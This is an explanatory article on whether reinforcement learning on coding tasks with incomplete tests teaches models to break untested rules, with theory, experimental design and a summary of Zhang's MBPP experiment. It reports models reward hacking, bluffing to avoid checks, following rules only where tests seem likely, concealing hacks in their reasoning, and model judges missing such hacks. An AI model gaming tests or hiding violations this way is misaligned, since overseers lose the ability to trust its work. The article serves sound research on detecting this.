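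To test the theory, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped test results at random. Without flips, the share of validation tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 12.8% to 20.8%. It reached 18.6% with J at 0.7, and between 14.6% and 16.0% with J at 0.3. With J at zero it barely changed, ending at 13.4%, and with J at -0.1 it fell to 0.16%. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they confirm the direction of learning but can't show where it would end.

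In the `top_scores` example, J starts at 0.5. Wrong programs start at 75%, are still at 60% after four steps, and will stay there. If J stayed at 0.5, the update used in the table above would bring them down to 29% after four steps and 2% after ten, and they would eventually vanish, as a simple reading of the theory predicts.

The reason is that J doesn't stay at 0.5. The suite accepts every A, so J equals the share of wrong programs it rejects, which is C / (B + C). As training removes C, J falls to 0.27 after one update, 0.12 after two and 0.02 after four. The tests still reject the same programs, but the model has stopped writing them, and the wrong programs that remain pass the suite, as A does.

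Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted by mistake. Random flips meet this assumption. A checker that wrongly accepts 70% of bad answers at random still rewards every kind of bad answer less, on average, than a good one, so training doesn't push the model toward any particular kind of bad answer. An omitted test instead makes the checker reward B every time. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but they used fixed rates in their experiments and left changing ones to future work.

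For the replicator update, their account needs only a small correction. The current value of J correctly gives the rate at which wrong programs are declining, but the first measurement can't be treated as permanent. Plain gradient steps undermine the conclusion more seriously. In very small steps from the same start, wrong programs fall from 75% to about 70% of the output, when C makes up about 13%. They then rise again as B gains on A, reaching 80% by the time C is down to 1%, even though J is positive throughout. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumption fails here, but it means that a positive J doesn't guarantee a decline in wrong programs when the checker's mistakes favour one type of program.

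The later stages of the drift would be slow, because when C is down to 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failing program and produce no update.

Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction in their survey. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format. The result about J holds for random errors. A model can learn to produce a feature that triggers a systematic error if it already produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. They also report a checker whose accuracy depended on the model it was checking. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models became stronger. This resembles the fall in J in the example, although they note that nobody has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how often such shifts produce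 errors that a model can exploit.

### When other tasks test the rule

A model trains on thousands of tasks with one set of weights, so an update on one task can change what the model writes for another. Some other task may well include a test that checks whether the function modifies its input. Training on that task could teach the model to copy lists everywhere, including on `top_scores`, where no test requires it.

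Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a first-order account of such effects, meaning one that holds for small steps. They apply it to models that choose between two verdicts, but it fits any choice between two options, such as keeping or breaking a rule. Let h_i be the probability that the model keeps the rule on task i, and x_i the log-odds of keeping it. One update changes the log-odds on task j by

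$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i\, \langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j \rangle, \qquad \mathbb{E}[P_i] = (n-1)\, h_i(1-h_i)\,(u_i - v_i)$$

Here n is the group size, u_i is the average reward of programs that keep the rule on task i, and v_i is the average reward of those that break it. The push P_i from a task is strong when u_i and v_i differ and the model is about as likely to keep the rule as to break it. It is zero when all the programs in a group keep the rule or all break it. The angle brackets denote an inner product of gradients, which measures how much a change in the weights that affects whether programs keep the rule on task i also affects whether they keep it on task j.

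Suppose that on every task, programs that keep the rule pass the other tests 60% of the time and programs that break it pass them 65% of the time. Copying the list might, for example, occasionally exceed a memory limit. Where a test checks the rule, keeping it earns 0.60 on average and breaking it earns 0. Where no test checks it, breaking it earns 0.05 more. If the model starts out equally undecided everywhere, violations on the untested tasks fall when

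$$s f \times 0.60 > (1 - f) \times 0.05$$

where f is the fraction of tasks that test the rule and s is the coupling, the average inner product between a tested and an untested task divided by the average between two untested ones. With s = 1, the break-even point is f = 0.077, or about one task in thirteen. With s = 0.5 it is one in seven. Below that, the small advantage of breaking the rule on many tasks outweighs the large advantage of keeping it on a few, and violations become more common.

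If a program loses no reward by keeping the rule, the right-hand side is zero. The untested tasks then neither encourage nor discourage violations, and any positive coupling to tasks that do test the rule will reduce them. A and B are in this situation when they tie, so a fairly small number of good tests elsewhere could determine which one training favors.

Bottman and Oblomkov have direct evidence that training on one task can affect performance on another this strongly. They trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "buggy" earned reward only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed, while "correct" always earned a fixed amount, even when it was wrong. The model could therefore bluff on a buggy function by answering "correct". In one run, they set the rewards so that an honest attempt earned 1.25 times as much as a bluff on average.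 After ten steps the model still recognised only 26% of buggy functions, because training on correct functions had made it more likely to answer "correct" for all functions. When they trained on buggy functions alone, the model recognised 92% of them after ten steps. But with no correct functions in training to maintain the "correct" verdict, by step 30 the model called every correct function buggy.

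This comparison is based on single runs, and the choice was a one-word verdict at the start of each answer. In the main setting, a logic task, the measured coupling was 1.03 before training, so an update moved the verdict almost equally on both kinds of problem. The coupling could be much weaker for a coding rule, because following it may require quite different code in each task.

The influence of other tasks also changes during training. Once the model almost always keeps the rule on the tasks that test it, h_i(1 - h_i) is close to zero there and those tasks have almost no influence. The untested tasks, where the model still makes both choices, then push it towards breaking the rule. On the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov saw the opposite reversal, towards honesty. When honest attempts were worth slightly more than bluffs, models fell from 99% honest answers to between 84% and 94% because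 the other problems pushed them towards bluffing. As the models' behaviour on those problems settled, this influence faded and honesty recovered to between 94% and 98%.

After such a reversal, a model that can distinguish tasks that test the rule from tasks that don't may learn to follow the rule only where a test is likely. If the model can't distinguish them, a drift towards breaking the rule also appears on the tested tasks, where some programs start to fail again, so training once more favours following the rule.

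Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme example of behaviour that splits in this way. They first trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two styles, each about half the time. One style gave correct answers to questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy on that label from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered accuracy on label B from 0.40 to zero. Training had selected the first style, including its refusals under label B, which was not used in this training. The researchers built in the styles and labels deliberately and don't claim that natural failures look like this.

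In the invented example above, if one task in ten tests the rule, a model that always keeps it earns 0.60 on average, and one that always breaks it earns 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585. Keeping the rule earns more because one in ten is above the break-even point of one in thirteen. But a model that keeps the rule only on the tested tasks earns 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.645, more than either. It would need some clue in the specification about which tasks those are. There may be no such clue if trainers omit tests at random, but if a whole category of tasks lacks the test, the category itself is a clue.

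## What evidence would show that an update raised the violation rate?

An omitted test can raise, lower or leave unchanged the share of violating programs, depending on the update rule, the failing programs and the tests used in other tasks. Arithmetic on an invented task can't show which happens in a real model, so a claim that training increased violations needs measurements. Six kinds of observation can provide evidence about such a claim, though some are much weaker than others.

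| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Violating programs get the highest reward in their group | The reward gives no incentive to keep the rule, and may give one to break it | Whether the update does anything about it |
| Violating programs have a positive advantage | The gradient computed from this group favours them | Whether their probability really rises |
| Their log-probability rises after one update, by more than that of compliant programs of similar length | The update moved the model towards these particular programs | Whether the model now writes such programs more often |
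| The violation rate among new samples rises on the training tasks | The model breaks the rule and passes more often on tasks it practised | Whether the omitted test is the cause |
| It rises more than in a control arm trained on the complete suite | The omitted test is the cause | Whether the model learned more than answers to those tasks |
| The same difference appears on held-out tasks that state the same rule | The change carries over to new tasks | Whether the model breaks the rule knowingly |

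None of these guarantees the next, and a later one can hold without an earlier one. If all eight programs in a group pass, B shares the highest reward but has an advantage of zero. With the complete suite and partial credit, B had a small positive advantage although A ranked above it. Violations can also rise on a task whose own groups never favoured them, because updates on other tasks change the same weights.

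### After a single update

A program with a positive advantage may still not become more likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which correct answers gained almost no probability, or lost some, and calls this *lazy likelihood displacement*. It happens because training against failing answers also pushes down the probability of rewarded answers that resemble them. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect grows when the model represents the two kinds of answer similarly, and when it already gave the failing answers a low probability.

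On `top_scores`, pushing C down could hold A back more than B, because A and C share their opening.

An experimenter can check this directly by saving some A and B programs before the update and computing the log-probability of each under the old and new weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a measurement of this kind for a single update, using an enlarged learning rate to make the changes visible. Repeating the update without the failing answers showed that including them can limit how much the probability of the rewarded answers rises.

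The programs compared should have similar lengths. A program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if an update raised each token's by 0.002, a 100-token program would gain 0.20 and a 125-token program would gain 0.25, even though the update favored neither kind of program. Zhang matched programs by length for this reason.

Measuring how often the model breaks the rule requires new samples, because even a clear gain in probability for B covers only the saved texts. The model can write B with many different names and layouts, and some of these versions may become less likely while the saved ones become more likely.

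### The two-arm experiment

Before any training, the experimenter chooses a rule and writes a check for it. For rule 3 of `top_scores`, the check copies the list, calls the function and compares the list with the copy. The experimenter then runs the check on programs known to follow the rule and programs known to break it, which can quickly expose a bad check. For example, if the check used a list already in descending order, B would sort it into the same order and the check would miss the violation.

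A small validation set gives weak assurance that a check is accurate. If the check flags none of 100 programs known to be compliant, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 compliant programs with no false alarms.

The check for violations must not be part of the reward. The control arm is trained on the complete suite, which includes a test for the rule, so the check should use different inputs from that test. Otherwise, the control arm will be scored on the same test it was trained on.

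Next, the experimenter samples programs from the untrained model, on the training tasks and on held-out tasks that state the same rule. The experimenter must use the same prompts, temperature (which sets how random the model's choices are) and length limit before and after training. Suppose a single word determined whether the model wrote A, B or C, with the earlier probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise B's share of the passing programs from 60% to 69% without any training.

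The experimenter then trains two copies of the model on the same tasks, with the same seeds, settings and number of steps. One copy gets its reward from the suite with the test omitted, and the other from the complete suite. The experimenter then samples from both and runs the check on every sample. Zhang's experiment on MBPP has this form, except that its control arm replaced the few original tests with about a hundred others instead of restoring one. A difference between its arms can therefore show the effect of the suite, but not of a particular missing rule.

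Two arms trained for the same number of steps can still learn different amounts. With all-or-nothing reward, for example, the earlier group of three B and five C programs produces an update in one arm but not the other. The experimenter should report how many groups produced an update in each arm. Resampling until the numbers match would change the mix of tasks, which is a worse problem.

Amplification requires a rise in the violation rate from its starting point as well as a difference from the control. If violations fall from 10% to 9% with the incomplete suite and from 10% to 3% with the complete one, omitting the test left the final rate six percentage points higher, but training did not increase violations in either arm.

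The analysis also needs to be chosen in advance. Zhang counted 106 valid ways to run one exploratory comparison, so someone who sees the results before choosing can easily settle on one that favours the expected answer.

### Why one measure is not enough

The violation rate and the violation share can move in opposite directions. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, a model writes 300 compliant, 100 violating and 600 failing programs before training, and 600 compliant, 120 violating and 280 failing programs after it. The violation rate rises from 10% to 12% of all programs, while the violation share falls from 25% to 17% of passing programs. A program that passes the tests is now less likely to break a rule, although the model writes more violating programs in total.

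It also helps to check how often failing programs break the rule. Suppose a quarter of passing programs and a quarter of failing programs break it, both before and after training, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%. The violation rate, measured as the share of all programs that pass and break the rule, then rises from 10% to 15%. The model breaks the rule as often as before, and the rate rises only because the model has become better at what the tests check.

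Pooling tasks can make the violation share rise after training even if it has not changed on any task. Suppose an easy task and a hard task are sampled equally often, and 5% of passing programs break the rule on the easy task and 50% on the hard one. If the pass rates are 80% and 10%, the pooled share is 10%. If training raises the pass rates to 90% and 50%, the pooled share rises to 21% because a larger fraction of the passing programs now comes from the hard task. Comparing the share before and after training on each task separately avoids this error.

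### Filtering without training

An experimenter can check whether training is needed to explain the violations among rewarded programs by running the untrained model's samples through the same tests. If the samples that pass break the rule as often as the programs rewarded during training, selection by the tests is enough to explain the violations.

Leaving out the filter would make the comparison unfair. In the earlier example, programs like B make up 37.5% of the untrained model's programs but 60% of those that pass. Someone who compared the unfiltered 37.5% with the 60% among rewarded programs would see a large increase, even though the tests had only removed programs like C.

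This control rules out the mistake of treating a reward record full of violating programs as proof that the model learned to write them. It does not show whether the violation rate has risen among all samples.

### Training on random rewards

Updates can change a model's habits even when the reward contains no information about them. An experimenter can measure this by training another copy of the model on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines these as a fair coin toss for each answer, independent of the answer and the task. The advantages then average zero for every kind of program, so the reward favours neither A nor B.

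*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards improved the scores of Qwen models but often failed to help Llama3 or OLMo2. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a set of maths problems with random rewards and 29.1 with real ones. The Qwen2.5-Math models often reasoned in code without running it, and *Spurious Rewards* reports that the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% with uninformative rewards. If the habit had broken an untested rule, someone who only compared violation rates before and after the update would have blamed the tests.

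Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which lets already common answers gain more probability in one update than rare ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that this bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and found gains in Llama and QwQ models too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that the starting model and the prompt matter. They replaced maths questions with random tokens and trained on random rewards, 32 times in each condition. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%, and the best run finished at 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. When they removed that instruction too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

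A random-reward arm therefore has to start from the same weights and use the same prompts as the main arms, and a published result for another model can't replace it. This control is especially relevant to this field because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. They recommend random-reward baselines for the same reason.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives a small example of the comparison. On logic puzzles, real rewards reduced how often the model wrote code in its answers, while random rewards had no significant effect. This suggests that the content of the reward caused the reduction.

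Random rewards complement the complete suite but can't replace it, because the two comparisons measure different effects. In the simple replicator model, four updates on the incomplete suite raise B from 37.5% to 59.3% of all programs. The complete suite lowers it to 2.6%, and random rewards, which contain no information, leave it at 37.5% on average. Training on the incomplete suite therefore raises B by 22 points relative to random rewards, and omitting the test raises it by 57 points relative to including it.

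Assigning rewards by coin toss also changes the amount of training. With a coin toss, all eight programs get the same reward in fewer than 1% of groups. This happens far more often with real test suites, so the random arm gets more updates. Shuffling the real rewards among the programs in each group would match real training more closely, because it keeps the number of passes in each group and breaks only the link between a program and its reward.

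### How many samples and tasks?

Suppose the violation rate is 10% in the control arm and 12% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level (two-sided), the number of independent samples per arm must be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88\big]}{(0.12 - 0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

However, programs written for the same task are not independent, because a model that breaks the rule once on a task will probably break it there again. If each task has m programs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number of programs grows by a factor of 1 + (m - 1)ρ, called the design effect. With eight programs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so each arm needs about 17,250 programs, or about 2,160 tasks.

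A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible guess, though the best measurement comes from maths problems rather than programs. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.530 among the checker's mistakes, so eight answers carried as much information as 1.70 independent ones. Xin notes that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the problem, which all the answers in a group share. This matters for explaining the mistakes but doesn't change the effective sample size, because programs for the same task also share its difficulty.

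Drawing more programs per task soon adds little information. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.5, eight programs provide as much information as 1.78 independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as two. The experiment would therefore still need more than 1,900 tasks.

Using the same tasks in both arms can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If the same tasks tend to elicit violations from both trained models, comparing the arms task by task removes the variation between tasks. If the underlying rates for each task are perfectly correlated across the arms, the experiment needs about 240 tasks instead of 2,160. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 620. An experimenter can estimate this correlation in a pilot run but shouldn't assume it is perfect, because the effect of training will differ from task to task.

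Many benchmarks are too small to detect such effects. Suppose an experiment uses 128 held-out tasks with eight programs for each, and pairing the results by task doesn't improve precision. If the violation rate were 10% in one arm, it would have to reach about 19% in the other for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Finding no difference in an experiment of that size would be weak evidence that omitting the test was harmless.

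### Why training runs are the unit

Those numbers describe two particular trained models. A claim about the effect of training on a suite is broader, because another run with the same suite would have produced a different model. A run's *seed* fixes its random choices, such as which programs it samples, and small early differences in those choices can grow during training.

In an extreme example, Mao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards. In one condition, they did sixteen training runs, each starting from an accuracy of 13.5%. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run finished at 80%. Someone who tested only that run on a million problems would have measured its accuracy very precisely but learned almost nothing about a typical run.

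The experimenter trains several pairs of models, one from each arm with the same seed, and takes the difference in violation rate within each pair. The *sign-flip test* calculates how often a total difference at least this large would arise if the suite made no difference. In that case, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so five pairs give 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of signs. If all five pairs show more violations with the incomplete suite, only one combination is as extreme, and the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. This is the lowest value five pairs can give, however large the differences are. The lowest two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so a two-sided test can't reach the usual 5% level. If one pair shows fewer violations with the incomplete suite, the one-sided p-value is at least 0.0625, even if that pair's difference is the smallest of the five.

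A sixth pair lowers the minimum one-sided p-value to 0.016, and a seventh lowers it to 0.008. A t-test can give smaller p-values with five pairs, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which is impossible to confirm from five numbers. The effect must also be large compared with the variation. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of two points, a 95% interval from five pairs extends about 2.5 points either side of the average, which is too wide to distinguish a two-point rise from zero. About ten pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

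Sharing a seed may not remove much of the variation, because the two runs diverge as soon as their test suites give the same program different rewards. Reducing the uncertainty about training requires more runs, since adding tasks only makes the estimate for each model more precise.

### Tests, model judges and human readers

A simple test can check a rule like the one about the input list, but not a rule such as "solve the problem in general, without special cases," so researchers use language models or people as judges. Gabor and colleagues compared these methods on three coding agents. They hid 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), asked several language models to judge the submitted code, watched for edits to the test files, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

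The hidden tests were poor detectors. Of the fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacking, three were crude heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and hidden test. On problems whose tests were sound, OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a judge, raised one false alarm and missed no case that the reviewers knew of.

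That result for the judge depends on only 12 confirmed cases. The reviewers also read mainly the 27 submissions that at least one method had flagged, so they probably missed any hack that no method flagged.

Gabor and colleagues chose the hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps, and a program like B would pass them all. A held-out test of the omitted rule would catch B every time, because detection depends on whether a test checks the rule, not on whether the agent can see the test.

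Later results for model judges are less favourable. The benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues consists of 517 coding sessions that a model wrote and engineers checked. Of these, 268 contain subtle hacks and 249 are clean. The best judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Judges had most trouble with hacks that can only be recognised by understanding what the code is for, a weakness the human readers did not share. Violations of an untested rule in the specification are likely to be hard for judges for the same reason.

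Agreement between judges is not a good substitute for accuracy. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases with clear labels, chosen mostly because they were hard, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and both were wrong on five of them. These cases don't give an overall error rate, but they show that two models can make the same mistake.

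Judges may be most useful after good tests have removed the obvious cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two model judges to audit 453 programs for graphics chips that had passed hidden tests and still appeared faster than the standard version. The audit led to six confirmed hacks.

A judge's errors also increase the number of samples the experiment needs. Gabor and colleagues quote figures from METR in which a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. With those error rates, a rise in the true violation rate from 10% to 12% would be measured as a rise from 12.5% to 14.0%, and detecting it would take about 7,300 independent samples per arm instead of 3,800.

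A judge's errors are a bigger problem if they change during training. Zhang measured how well judges separate wrong programs that passed the tests from correct ones, using the AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 0.89 on programs by small models but only 0.62 on its own programs. Another strong model did no better on those programs, so the experiment gave no sign that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. Stronger models may write wrong programs that are harder to spot. If so, a judge could miss more violations as training improves the model, and the measured rate could fall while the true rate stayed the same.

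The judge should therefore not know which arm or stage of training a program came from. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Human readers can supply the reference labels by reading a random sample from each arm, including unflagged programs. If a short test can check a rule, the test is still better than the judge, which should be used to find violations the test's author did not foresee.

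### What a claim about intent would need

Even a clear difference on held-out tasks would not show that the model breaks the rule knowingly, because it could have picked up a habit of writing `.sort`. Showing intent would require evidence that the model recognised the rule and acted on a belief about the tests.

The model's written reasoning is an obvious source of evidence, but it is hard to score. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), judges labelled the reasoning behind 491 confirmed hacks by whether it acknowledged the hack or concealed it. GPT-5.5 labelled 35.4% of the cases deceptive, while a human annotator who hadn't seen the judges' labels did so for 24.0% of a random sample of 150. The difference between the models that produced the hacks was much larger, with about 30% of a Qwen model's hacks labelled deceptive and nearly all of a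 Llama model's. This gap may partly reflect what each model tends to write down, so the labels alone can't establish what either one intended.

An experimenter could get more direct evidence by changing what the model believes about the tests. The model would get the same tasks with three versions of the specification: the original, one that repeats the rule, and one that repeats the rule and adds that a test checks it. The second version is needed because mentioning a test also reminds the model of the rule. If violations fall equally with both additions, the model had probably overlooked the rule. If they fall much further when the model expects a test, its behaviour depends on whether it thinks a violation will be caught. If neither addition makes a difference, the experimenter would have to check whether the model can follow the rule at all.

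## What happened when models were trained on tests known to accept wrong programs?

Zhang's preprint of July 2026 describes an experiment close to the two-arm design. It used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose original tests accept some wrong programs, and MBPP+, which adds tests for the same exercises. The model's reward came from the original tests in one arm (about 3 per task) and from the extra tests alone in the control arm (about 105 per task). Both arms trained on the same 250 tasks with the same seeds, settings and number of steps.

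Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting data. The first model was Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters. Two replications, with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), had their own preregistration. Each arm had five runs of 400 GRPO steps, with groups of eight and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

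The two suites have no test in common on 313 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. This mattered little, because only 1.4% of the programs that earned reward from the extra tests failed an original test. After training, Zhang evaluated each model on 128 other MBPP tasks and on 164 tasks from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark, and scored both arms with the extra tests.

Zhang counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails an extra one. But the extra tests contain errors too, so some of these programs are correct. Calling them *flagged programs* leaves open which ones are wrong.

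### Finding the gaps before training

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran each program on both the original and the extra tests. A task's *leakiness* is the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4. For Qwen, 15.3% of all the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, but about two-thirds of the tasks had a leakiness of zero.

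This audit took few resources and predicted well which tasks would reward flagged programs during training. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the flagged share of its rewarded programs was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama, where 1 would mean that the tasks ranked in the same order on both measures. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since the correlation for Qwen was still 0.79 after adjusting for it. On the 77 training tasks with a measured gap, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded programs were flagged, against 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all flagged programs came from 18 tasks.

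The audit missed some gaps on tasks that the untrained model rarely solved. For each of the three models, one task looked clean in the audit, but more than half of the programs rewarded on it in training were flagged. The audit had found only one, four and one passing programs for these tasks. Even when all four passing programs are sound, the true leakiness could be as high as 60%. Programs sampled during training exposed gaps in 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit.

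After training, flagged programs appeared mostly on tasks where the audit had already found them, so the high correlations are also a first hint that the model discovered few new ways to satisfy the original tests. New ways would have earned flagged rewards on tasks where the untrained model had produced no flagged programs.

### How many of the flagged programs were wrong?

MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a reference solution for each task, and some of those solutions are faulty. The task `max_run_uppercase` asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. Its reference solution overwrites the longest run found so far with the latest one, so for "Aaa" the tests expect 0 instead of 1. In total, 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers, so every correct program fails the suite. Five of the flagged programs also failed tests with correct expected answers. These five broke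 the rule in the task description, and Zhang counted them as wrong.

Another task says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also removes names with a capital after the first letter. The description never mentions this rule, but the tests enforce it, so a program that does exactly what the description asks fails 38 of 111 extra tests. A third task requires a whole number as input, but three of its extra tests supply decimals, and Zhang excused all 97 programs flagged on that task. On a fourth task, correct but slow programs timed out on large inputs.

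Some tasks had both kinds of flagged program. One such task asks whether an expression is balanced, and an extra test uses an empty expression, for which the description doesn't determine an answer. Of the 81 programs flagged on this task, 60 failed only that test, and Zhang didn't count them as wrong. Zhang still counted the other 21 as wrong because they failed for other reasons.

Zhang classified all 2,821 flagged programs from the Qwen runs under written rules and verified 1,342 of them (47.57%) as wrong. The share had been 68.84% under the first version of the rules and 59.91% under a later one. It fell because Zhang kept finding faults in the extra tests. Each new rule could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, so the revisions worked against the claim that training had rewarded wrong code.

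The 95% interval for this share is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks produced many of the flagged programs. The test errors are concentrated too. If every task counts equally, the average share of wrong programs is 81%. The figure was 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama. However, Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly, and 9.3% of the failures among them involved invalid Python.

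Getting workable labels took several attempts. In a first hand check of 24 flagged programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In a second check of 20 programs labelled wrong, the evidence overturned six labels. Both checks failed before Zhang had any experimental results, and the full audit replaced them.

Language models that read the code without running it gave some independent support. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 separated the verified wrong programs from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.96 for both DeepSeek and Llama. Program length alone gave AUCs of 0.67 and 0.63, respectively. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed part of the project's code, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which hadn't, did nearly as well.

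### More reward, but similar accuracy

Training on the original tests produced much higher rewards. For Qwen, about 58.8% of programs earned reward in the original-test arm and 50.4% in the control arm, a difference of 8.37 percentage points. Flagged programs account for practically all of that difference, since they made up 8.82% of all programs in the original-test arm, or about 15% of the rewarded ones. (One passage of the preprint gives 8.82% as a share of rewarded programs, but its counts only fit a share of all programs.) Someone comparing only the reward curves would have concluded that the model learned more from the original tests.

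On held-out tasks, the control arm led by only 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, below the preregistered threshold of 1.5, and five other ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07. For Llama, the upper bound on the held-out MBPP tasks alone exceeded 1.5 points because its results varied more.

The 1.5-point margin is large relative to the gains from training. Both Qwen arms improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, which averages to about 2 points over all 292 tasks. The margin is nearly three-quarters of that average gain, and the upper bound of 0.75 points is more than a third of it. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

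Averaging over all the held-out tasks can also hide a larger loss on the tasks that matter most. Only 47 of the held-out tasks were MBPP tasks with a measured gap in their original tests. If the whole loss fell on those 47, an average loss of 0.75 points across all the held-out tasks would mean a loss of about 4.7 points on the 47.

Zhang compared the arms on those 47 tasks only after seeing the data. Qwen did 1.60 points worse on them after training on the original tests, and the difference had the same sign for all five seeds. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and without them the interval included zero. When Zhang corrected for the 106 ways of dividing up the tasks, the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.39. In the replications, DeepSeek did 1.39 points *better* after training on the original tests, while Llama's difference was in the same direction as Qwen's but too uncertain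 to confirm it.

None of these comparisons measures the violation rate. A model that replaced failing programs with violating ones would score the same on the extra tests, since both kinds fail them. The held-out result puts an upper bound on how many correct programs the model lost by training on the original tests, but whether training amplified violations depends on what happened to the flagged programs.

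### Did training make the flagged programs more common?

Among groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was flagged in 11.9% of cases for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama. Only flagged programs could get a positive advantage in those groups. The pattern was much stronger on tasks where every passing program in the audit had failed the extra tests. In the groups on these tasks with both passes and failures, 94.6% of the rewarded programs were flagged, and only 14.9% of the groups contained a program that passed both suites.

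Yet the flagged share of rewarded programs hardly changed. For Qwen it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Llama's share was also flat, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. About 7% of rewarded programs were verified as wrong, and Zhang could exclude a rise in that share of more than about one percentage point over the 400 steps. The distribution across tasks also stayed the same, with a correlation with the audit of 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late.

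Zhang then checked whether the errors existed before training. For each of eleven tasks with a recurring error, Zhang identified the characteristic wrong output and looked for it in new samples from the three untrained models. In five of these tasks, described above, the extra tests were largely at fault. The table shows how often the wrong output occurred on the other six.

| MBPP task | Untrained models, all programs | Untrained models, flagged programs only | Flagged programs in training |
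|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 29% | 64% | 61% |
| 287 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 435 | 50% | 78% | 90% |
| 576 | 69% | 100% | 97% |
| 786 | 48% | 69% | 68% |
| 790 | 40% | 100% | 97% |

The last column contains only programs that passed the original tests, so the increase in every error from the first column to the last does not by itself show that training made these errors more common. Applying the same filter to the untrained models' programs raises their figures to the trained level on five of the six tasks. Over all eleven tasks, the untrained models' filtered figures matched or exceeded the trained models' on nine. That count depends on how the three models are combined. It is seven if their programs are pooled, and ten if models with fewer than five flagged programs are left out.

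This is the strongest evidence for selection, because the original tests rewarded errors that the models already made before training. The evidence doesn't show whether training changed how often the models made those errors, because it compares the types of error among flagged programs, not the number of flagged programs.

Zhang also looked for signs that the model had settled on a particular exploit. On the task with the largest recurring error, all 55 programs verified as wrong were different from one another. This is only limited evidence that the model had not settled on one. About 95% of all flagged programs in the Qwen runs were distinct, so few repeats would be expected among 55, and two programs can contain the same mistake under different variable names.

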